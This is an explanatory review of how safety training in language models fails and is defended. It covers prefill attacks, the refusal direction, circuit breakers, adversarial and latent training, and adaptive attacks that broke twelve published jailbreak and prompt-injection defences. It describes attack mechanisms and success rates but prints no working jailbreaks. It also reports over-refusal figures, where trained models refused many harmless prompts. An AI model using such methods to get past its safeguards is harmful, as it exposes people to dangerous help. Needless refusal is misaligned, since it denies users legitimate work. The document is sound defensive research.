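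*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 9 November 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When the researchers started its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every domain they tested, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It raised the odds of harmful help by a factor of up to about 55,000, far more than the public templates in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* did.

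Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, so by the time of this report an attacker can probably choose between the hosted service and a private copy. The choice matters mainly for the 0.3% figure. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two setups of the earlier Kimi K3. The version hosted by Moonshot had a filter and reasoned before answering, while the official weights on another company's servers ran without either. A refusal rate measured on the hosted version could therefore overstate how often the model itself refuses. The 99.4% figure doesn't have this problem, because anyone with the weights can write the start of a reply.

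Besides training the model to refuse, Moonshot said at launch that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the company removed security-related data from two stages of training. On Moonshot's internal test of writing working exploits, a version trained without this removal solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The released model could therefore still do much of what its refusals were meant to prevent. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi and Mythos did about equally well on three new simulated networks built for testing cyberattacks.

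Maier recounts that Moonshot had already defended publishing the weights by arguing that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old code for flaws. Both arguments concern how much harm the model's abilities could add, and neither depends on its refusals working. The first relies on a comparison that outsiders couldn't check at the time.

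### Two ways safety training can fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two causes for this combination of reliable refusal and easy failure. It studied early chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

They called one of them competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. The model usually refuses when a harmful request is stated plainly. An attacker can change the balance by wording the request so that refusing would break another instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. Training sets the balance only for inputs like those in its examples, and an attacker can look for others.

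The false claim of authority that defeated DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits this description well. Developers want a model to follow the standing instructions of the business that deploys it, and a forged instruction exploits the same behavior.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a rare language or a simple code without applying the refusals it learned from ordinary conversations. In the 2023 experiments, an encoding that worked against GPT-4 failed against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because only GPT-4 could read it well enough to answer.

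Wei and his coauthors tried their attacks on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' red-teaming. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that scale alone won't achieve this.

Companies retired those models long ago, but similar gaps still appear. An evaluation of Kimi K3's cyber abilities by NIST, the US standards institute, found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits as an agent, using tools to work through the task instead of just answering questions. The refusals Kimi K3 learned in conversation may not have carried over to agent work. Alternatively, Moonshot may never have tried to teach it to refuse such tasks, in which case the gap was a policy choice rather than a failure to generalise.

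Competing objectives can explain why a supplied opening helps an attacker, since a sudden refusal is an odd way to continue a cooperative answer. But they don't explain a jump as large as 0.3% to 99.4%. Looking at where in an answer safety training has its effect helps explain the size of the jump.

### The first few tokens

Each token of an answer depends on the request x and on everything written so far, so the probability of a whole answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ is a product:

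P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very rare by shrinking only the first factor, the probability that the model starts to comply. Suppose safety training cuts this probability from 90% to 0.1% for some request. The full harmful answer becomes 900 times less likely, even if every later factor stays the same. But an attacker who writes the opening of the answer bypasses the first factor and removes all of this protection.

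Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training works largely in this way. They studied Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, comparing the pretrained version of each with the version that had been through safety training. They gave both versions a harmful request together with the first part of a harmful answer, and measured how far their predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. At position t it is

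D(t) = Σ P_safe(v) · log( P_safe(v) / P_base(v) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token v, and both probabilities take the request and the first t − 1 tokens of the answer as given. D(t) was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the original would have done.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse by supplying the opening of a refusal to models without safety training. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to 2.1% when its reply had to start with a short apology and refusal. Pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal usually continues, so much of what safety training had to add was the habit of starting one.

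Ordinary training data encourages this shortcut because the refusals in it start at the first word, and no examples show a harmful answer being abandoned halfway. Qi and colleagues argue that the same shallowness makes refusals easy to remove by further fine-tuning.

### A direction inside the network

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues found that refusal also has a simple internal mechanism. A model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, harmful and harmless requests tended to separate along one direction in that space. Cancelling the activity along this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing, and adding to it made them refuse harmless requests.

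In one small model, they also found that GCG-style gibberish suffixes weakened activity along the same direction. An attack through the prompt and an edit to the parameters may therefore disable the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that several directions can control refusal, so "single" was probably too strong, but several is still very few for a network of this size.

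This result could explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained capable after a jailbreak. If refusal depends on a small signal that is largely separate from the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, an attacker can suppress the signal without disturbing that knowledge.

### Fifty models with supplied openings

If safety training is shallow, supplying the opening of a model's response should bypass it in almost any conventionally trained model, and larger models should be no more resistant. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested both predictions on 50 open-weight models from six developers. They ran the models directly from the weights, so no external filter could affect the results.

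They used 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about weapons that could cause mass casualties, and 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply as substantial help. For comparison, they also sent each request 115 times without an opening, the same number of attempts the attacker had (23 times five).

The first prediction held up well. With five tries at the single most effective kind of opening, the attacker succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and on over 90% for models including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. With all 115 tries, success was close to 100% for nearly every model. Repeating a request without any jailbreak also worked well against some models. An updated DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests when the testers kept asking, so a refusal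 rate based on asking once can be misleading.

Size made little difference within most model families. In one group of Qwen3 reasoning models, the larger ones were easier to attack, but in FAR.AI's earlier refusal test, larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted GCG better. The shallow account can explain both findings, because a larger model may be harder to trick into starting a harmful answer, but this doesn't help if the attacker writes the start.

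Some cooperative openings work much better than others, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. If only the first few tokens mattered, any cooperative opening would do. Across six recent model setups, a general statement of willingness worked on an average of just 19.6% of requests, while openings that named the topic reached 47.1% and the most effective kind, which was more elaborate, reached 73.7%. These models can often return to refusing after a few cooperative words, so their refusals are deeper than the simplest version would suggest, but a better-written opening can still get past them.

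Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and the testers placed the opening at the start of that reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically wrote the harmful material there, in organised detail, and then often refused in the final answer. By then, an attacker running the model had already read the instructions. In these cases refusal seems tied to the start of the final answer, much as detection by FAR.AI's hardened classifiers was tied to one part of the text.

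OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did better. Even when testers used all 115 openings in its reasoning, they got harmful help on only 25% of requests. Bypassing the reasoning stage raised the success rate to at least 99%, but also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. An opening tailored to GPT-OSS worked on 92.2% of requests and lowered its mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

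Qwen3-Next Thinking was the other partial exception. The best general-purpose opening worked on about 32% of requests, and the full set on 75%. A tailored opening worked on 54.8%, or 83.8% when the testers also cut the reasoning short. Struppek and colleagues see real progress in both models, but they wrote the tailored opening for GPT-OSS without extensive prompt engineering, and testing only general-purpose attacks would have made that model look far safer than it was.

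The study also compared these attacks with "abliterated" models, which are copies edited to suppress the refusal direction. With five tries per request, the edited versions of Qwen3-Next Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS gave harmful help on 78.2%, 91.6% and 98.3% of requests. An attacker gets about the same rates from the full set of openings without editing the model. On quality, the judge model preferred the edited models' answers for both versions of Qwen3-Next, but preferred the answers from supplied openings for GPT-OSS.

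### What shallowness leaves out

In two of the three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attacker changed only the instructions, and the model wrote the first tokens of its reply itself. Shallow training helps explain why the rest of the answer followed so easily, but not why a forged claim of authority changed the opening. Competing objectives explain the changed opening, so the two explanations work better together.

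The theory also doesn't distinguish between methods of safety training, though the method may matter a good deal. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, ran GCG on 13 open models from 2023 and 2024. Six, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, had learned safety from comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven had only learned to imitate example conversations. Many of the seven refused plainly worded harmful requests, but attack text made them comply more often than the first six and took fewer steps to find.

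The six models trained on comparisons were much more resistant. Attack text developed on other models had almost no effect on them, and even text optimised directly against the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Several of the six had also been through extensive human red-teaming, so the training method may not fully explain their resistance.

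Qi and colleagues also found shallow safety training in Llama-2's chat models, among others. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the 7-billion-parameter version went on to give harmful help 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens in place, it did so 57.0% of the time. Resistance to one well-known attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, even one that takes much less work.

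### Making refusal deeper

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, which it had not practiced. Each training example contained a harmful request and a refusal. In half of the examples the refusal came immediately, as usual. In the others it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness.

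| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the same set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

So refusal can go deeper, and in this model it took very little data. The gain against GCG was much smaller, perhaps because none of the new examples resembled GCG's output. The supplied openings were similar to the model's training examples, so openings in a different style would have been a harder test.

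*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement using a different method. The researchers started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and presented the training material in stages. They then measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Across three models, the staged version suppressed these tokens about three times as much in total as the standard method. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The models also resisted supplied openings better.

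Kimi K3.1 Pro came out more than two years after Qi and colleagues published their remedy, but a few lines of supplied text still defeated the model almost every time. Moonshot may not have used this kind of training. If it did, the training failed against an attack it is meant to stop, on a model hundreds of times larger than the one in the original experiment.

Some evidence suggests that models detect more harm than they act on. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined internal activity while models were partway through harmful answers and found that signs of harmfulness became clearer as the answer went on. The signal was weak at the answer's own tokens but strong when the researchers inserted the special marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which is where a model usually decides whether to refuse. A company that hosts a model could insert such markers during long answers and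 stop any answer that looks harmful. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the markers out, so this safeguard has the same limitation as an outer filter.

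## Stronger safety fine-tuning under adaptive attack

Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly changes how an answer begins, so researchers have looked for training that is harder to get around. Some train the model on successful jailbreaks. Others perturb its internal activations during training, or train it to become incoherent when it starts to produce something harmful. All of these methods did well in their developers' own tests, which mostly used general-purpose attacks.

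### Attacks in text and attacks inside the model

The adversarial training that FAR.AI gave its classifiers can also teach a chat model to refuse jailbreaks. The objective is

min over θ of Σ [ max over a of L(θ, a(x), y) ]

where θ is the model's parameters, a(x) is an attacked version of the request x, and y is a refusal. The loss L is small when the model is likely to give the refusal. The attacker looks for the version with the largest loss, and the developer then adjusts θ to reduce it.

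A 2024 method called R2D2 trains a model on attacks found with GCG, a slow search that makes the training take far more computation. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, counted 6,558 times as many passes through the network as for plain refusal training. The protection is also narrow. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested a Mistral model trained with R2D2 and found that GCG succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests, while PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, succeeded on 59.9%.

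Latent adversarial training avoids the search for words. Think of the model as two functions, f, which turns the prompt into internal activations, and g, which turns those activations into an answer. The simulated attacker adds a disturbance δ between the two:

attacker: choose δ, no larger than ε, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

developer: choose θ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

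Activations are continuous numbers, so gradient-based search finds a good δ quickly. The researchers hoped that a disturbance at this more abstract level would stand in for many different wordings. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four evenly spaced layers and applied similar disturbances to the input. Training took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, but less than 1/700 as many as R2D2.

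On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of GCG fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in a style similar to the harmful ones. The researchers could still jailbreak it by hand, though they found this relatively difficult.

Circuit breakers, the method that Zou and colleagues proposed, target the harmful answer instead of the prompt. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs the same text through both copies. Let h_old and h_new be their internal activity. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

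rerouting loss, on harmful text = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

retain loss, on harmless text = ‖h_old − h_new‖

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss pushes the new model's activity on harmful text away from the pattern that would have let it continue competently, while the second keeps its activity on harmless text where it was. Early in training, nearly all the weight is on the first loss, and by the end the two have equal weight. If an attacker gets the model to start a harmful answer, the answer should then break down, however the request was worded.

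This directly addresses shallow refusals, and the published results were impressive. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of supplied openings fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and the average over ten tests, one of them with no attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Scores for general ability barely changed. The two teams used different requests and judges, so the starting rate for supplied openings differs from the one in the latent training study, and the results can't be used to rank the two methods.

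### The price in refusals

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how many more harmless requests a model refuses after training on jailbreaks. They used two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and let each model's own failures decide what it would train on:

1. Take 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and draw 64 answers to each from the model.
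2. Have three judge models vote on whether each answer is harmful. A prompt's difficulty is the share of its 64 answers that are harmful.
3. Keep the prompts that work sometimes but not always. A prompt that never works has nothing to teach, and one that always works leaves no safe answer to copy. This left 2,388 prompts for the larger model and 2,488 for the smaller.
4. Train the model on the hardest half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own harmless answers.

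For comparison, they also trained on a random half of the prompts. In two other versions, they alternated the attacks with an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as long role-playing scenarios that end with an innocent request.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless lookalikes, two tests | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
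| 8B, before | 11.5% | 22.4%, 20.2% | 4.5% |
| 8B, hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8%, 80.4% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6%, 74.3% | 35.7% |
| 8B, hardest attacks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0%, 51.2% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random attacks and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0%, 39.8% | 16.7% |
| 3B, before | 20.1% | 14.3%, 21.8% | 5.1% |
| 3B, hardest attacks | 1.1% | 90.0%, 94.1% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random attacks | 0.9% | 91.4%, 92.3% | 43.5% |
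| 3B, hardest attacks and lookalikes | 3.4% | 66.2%, 72.5% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random attacks and lookalikes | 6.8% | 52.4%, 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training on attacks alone cut attack success to between 1% and 3%, but the models then refused 74% to 94% of the harmless lookalikes because they had learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak. Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain these refusals. When Gupta and colleagues trained the larger model on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, its refusal of lookalikes rose by 8 to 10 points, compared with about 60 points when they trained it on the hardest attacks.

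Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the fine-tuning data cut refusal of such prompts to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, while attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues take the larger model's lower refusal rate as a sign that capacity matters for telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. That would be a benefit of scale, but two models are too few to establish it.

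The tradeoff is worse when fewer of the messages that look like jailbreaks are harmful. Suppose the larger model receives 1,000 such messages, and 100 of them are harmful. Based on the WildJailbreak figures, training on the hardest attacks would prevent about 9 harmful answers and add about 553 refusals of harmless messages, or about 59 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. Training on the hardest attacks and lookalikes would add about 37 refusals for each harmful answer prevented, and training on random attacks and lookalikes would add about 19.

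The measured increase in refusals of harmless requests also depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. Llama-3 with latent adversarial training answered nearly all the harmless requests in a test by the method's inventors. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced compliance from 66.0% to 44.4% on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose exaggerated refusal. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised Llama-3's over-refusal rate on ordinary user conversations from 2.2% to 6.2%.

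More robust training doesn't always increase over-refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports over-refusal on Llama-3-8B of 39.5% with refusal training, 28.5% with latent adversarial training and 16.5% with circuit breakers. The circuit-breaker rate may be lowest partly because the training data included XSTest itself. Including it is a version of the remedy Gupta and colleagues used, but it also makes XSTest a poor test of over-refusal in the resulting model.

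### Attackers who know the defence

All the attack success rates in the Gupta study come from fixed sets of prompts, which can miss many successful attacks. The 8-billion-parameter model failed on 11.5% of WildJailbreak prompts before any extra training, but when Hu and colleagues ran five attacks on the same model, at least one worked for each of 100 harmful requests.

They also retested the stronger training methods. Against latent adversarial training, four of the five attacks succeeded on at most 15% of requests, but the fifth succeeded on 94%. The fifth attack used a second language model to write natural-sounding prompts that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer, and it didn't exploit any detail of the defence. Without it, latent adversarial training would have looked close to a solution. Circuit breakers also failed on 94% of requests, counting a request as a failure if any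 of the five attacks succeeded.

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers with an attack on the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, and reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama-3. A month after that work was published, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised these rates to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the attack's optimiser and starting point. Also checking 20 answers per request during the attack raised both rates to 100%. This last step gave the attacker a larger budget, but the first two changes only improved the attack's design. The same attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, so the result shows that the claimed protection was false, rather than that circuit breakers created a new weakness.

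*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a related attack by Bailey and others, who searched for inputs that produced harmful answers while keeping the model's internal activity indistinguishable from its activity in a harmless conversation. The attack got past several defences that monitor or alter internal activity.

The broadest test of this kind came from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences:

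- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks or harmful output.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that look for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

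Only RPO and circuit breakers were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The others defend against prompt injection, so the study is evidence about how people test defences in general more than about safety fine-tuning.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones most likely to work on each defence. One followed gradients, as GCG does. Another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. A third kept a pool of promising attacks and had a language model vary them, and the fourth was a crowd of human volunteers. Each proposed an attack, observed how well it worked and used the result to improve the next one.

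The next table compares a fixed attack with the evolving pool on tasks from AgentDojo, which tests AI agents that use tools such as email. The search used up to 800 queries per scenario. The underlying model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
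| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% |

The other four defences did no better. The reinforcement-trained attacker succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, 100% against circuit breakers, and every case the researchers tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

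The fixed attack was a poor test of robustness even without an added defence. It never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could therefore have added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully reported that the fixed attack never succeeded.

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the defenses in the table, but with it in place, Gemini completed only 39% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 74%.

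People did better still in a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two had lower rates than the search. But the combined result still matters to a company that releases a model, because many people can attack it.

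Nasr and colleagues blame the failures on training against attacks collected in advance, not on adversarial training in general. They point out that in computer vision, adversarial training helped when developers generated new attacks against the model as it changed. R2D2 and latent adversarial training both do this, but neither was among the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested. The results from Zou and from Hu suggest that, as in computer vision, these two methods protect mainly against attacks like those used in training.

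### What cost and access are worth

Defenders can fairly answer that a safeguard is useful even if an expert can break it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded how much computation an attack required. They asked whether someone with ample computing power could break a defence, and they argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. A company worried about casual attackers has good reason to care whether an attack takes a day or a minute. The researchers accept that filters can usefully stop unsophisticated attackers.

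The defences increased the number of queries an attack needed in some cases, though not by much. The search needed a median of 13 queries for its first success against unprotected Gemini and 46 when PIGuard was present. Those medians exclude scenarios in which it never succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 queries to 110. Hundreds of queries might get an account banned, but that would not stop a patient attacker with several accounts.

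Making jailbreaks hard to find also deters attackers less as models improve. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, argues that attackers weigh the effort of finding a jailbreak against what the model can do for them. Some groups may already be able to break current models and be waiting for better ones. If that's right, seeing few attacks after a model's release is weak evidence that its defence works.

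The other reply is that these attacks used access that real attackers may not have. The attack on input embeddings needs the model's parameters, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong for closed models. In the Nasr study, the reinforcement-trained attacker used the probabilities that the circuit-breaker model assigned to harmful text, which a commercial service may not reveal. The search attack on filters received each filter's confidence score. Withholding such information should make these attacks harder.

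Keeping the defence secret probably wouldn't stop attackers. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON worked, and in 95% with full information. The human competitors had limited feedback and weren't told which defence they faced. Secrecy therefore seems to give some protection against a particular attacker, but not enough to rely on, and it gives none to a model with open weights.

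### Defences tested adaptively from the start

*Revisiting JBShield* calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims, but not all studies do it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), which speeds up the adversarial training of classifiers, defers testing against attacks that exploit detailed knowledge of its defence. Two other 2026 studies tested their methods more rigorously.

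Hu and colleagues argue that earlier training covered too little of the language people use. A developer wants a low worst-case loss ℓ averaged over everything people might write, but can only train on a finite collection:

what matters = E[ℓ] over all natural requests

what training reduces = average of ℓ over the collection

A model may resist every small perturbation of the requests in its training set and still fail when one is rephrased in the past tense. To fill such gaps in the training data, the researchers started from harmful answers and used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to write 1,000 prompts for each answer. They kept the 16 that worked best for each and trained the target model on them while also perturbing its input embeddings.

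The training cut the share of requests that broke Llama-3-8B to 36% when all five attacks were allowed, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the share was 18%, compared with 75%. Both parts of the training were necessary, since using the new prompts without the disturbances left Llama-3 at 88%. In a separate experiment, adding variety by going from 1 to 16 prompts per answer cut the strongest attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, so a company that could afford far more prompts might do better.

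However, the prompts in that strongest attack are written in the same way as the training data, which favours the new method. Compliance on XSTest also fell, from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama-3 and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, went further and trained a new attacker against every defended model. Their defence starts from pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. Since the original model usually refuses the plain one, they train the model to treat the disguised one in the same way. The loss is

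Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_old(plain)‖²

summed over every layer and over about six tokens just before the reply begins, which are identical in both prompts. For comparison, they also trained models on the same pairs to copy the original model's written reasoning and refusal.

The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with reinforcement learning. It had 40 attempts at each of 85 requests it hadn't been trained on, and it had access to the target's earlier replies. The table gives success rates for fixed jailbreaks first, then for the adaptive attacker.

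| Model | No added defence | Matching internal activity | Copying refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2%, 94% | 4.5%, 1% | 0.0%, 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6%, 100% | 0.0%, 0% | 18.4%, 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2%, 100% | 2.4%, 14% | 51.0%, 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5%, 88% | 11.2%, 33% | 14.3%, 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0%, 97% | 1.0%, 0% | 0.0%, 15.3% |

These are the best adaptive results for any fine-tuning method discussed so far. On three of the five models, the defence cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. The models trained to match internal activity also resisted supplied openings, refusing at least 98% of the time when the researchers replaced their reasoning with reasoning that favoured compliance.

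The same method did much worse against prompt injection. On Qwen3-8B, it cut the success rate of one set of fixed attacks from 64.8% to 0.7%, but an adaptive attacker with eight tries still succeeded on 59.3% of examples. Copying the original model's replies cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to 2.5%, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded on 94.4% of examples, compared with 96.3% for the undefended model.

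The jailbreak results also have some gaps. The attacker was a small model, and in experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, attackers did badly against more capable targets. The models haven't been tested against a crowd of human attackers. Scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 3 to 8 points, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the models now refuse harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The training included only 100 harmless prompts, all of them ordinary, and Gupta and colleagues found that wrongful refusals occur on the ones that resemble jailbreaks.

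Shah and colleagues also warn that an attacker with access to gradients might bypass their defense. They found that their training mostly shifts the model's activations along one direction, similar to the refusal direction that Arditi and others identified. When they subtracted that direction from the defended Qwen3-8B's activations while it was running, the model again complied with most jailbreaks.

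## Training models to reason about safety rules

The training methods covered so far show a model how to behave and leave it to infer the rules. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The company used the method on its o-series reasoning models. According to the *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first of these, o1, to write a long chain of thought before replying.

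### How the method works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames two features of ordinary safety training for jailbreaks and needless refusals. The model has to answer at once, even when a request is borderline, and it has to work out the developer's standards from large sets of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment changes both:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
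2. Take requests sorted by safety category, put the rules for that category in the model's standing instructions, and have the model reason and answer.
3. Have a judge model that can also read the rules score the results, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the rules from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which the same judge rewards answers that follow the rules.

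The deletion in step 4 forces the model to learn the rules. If x is the request, z the reasoning and y the answer, then

data: (z, y) drawn from P(z, y | rules, x)

training: choose θ to maximise log P_θ(z, y | x)

The reasoning cites rules that are no longer in the prompt, so the model must remember the rules to predict the reasoning well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's Constitutional AI also start from written standards, but they use the standards only to produce labels, and the model never learns the text.

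There are two reasons to expect this training to carry over to new attacks better than training on examples of refusal does. First, many rules fit the same set of examples, and a model may learn the wrong one. FAR.AI's classifiers, for instance, learned to treat odd text as suspicious only near the end of an input. A written rule excludes many of these shortcuts. Second, reasoning gives the model time to work out what a request is for before deciding whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, recalls the policy on illegal activity and refuses. Encodings worked against GPT-4 in 2023 because it could read them but didn't apply its refusals to them. Deliberative alignment lets a model use that reading ability to recognise requests it should refuse.

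In the first results, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. On one of the company's hardest jailbreak tests, o1 scored 84 out of 100, compared with 22 for earlier models, according to a version of the launch announcement that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used as study material.

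Improving on both measures at once is unusual, since training on jailbreaks tends to make models refuse more of everything. But OpenAI measured over-refusal with XSTest, which uses short questions that only sound dangerous, so the result doesn't show how o1 would handle the long role-playing scenarios that Gupta's models wrongly refused. The jailbreaks also came from a fixed collection. And because o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the rules.

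*STAIR*, a 2025 method that trains a model to reason step by step about safety, provides better evidence that reasoning helps. On StrongREJECT, which is also a fixed test, a Llama model trained this way scored 0.88 out of 1, which was 0.15 higher than with the best competing method.

### Thinking time as a defence

If reasoning protects a model, more reasoning should protect it better. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by letting o1-preview and o1-mini think for longer. They didn't train the models against the attacks or warn them in advance.

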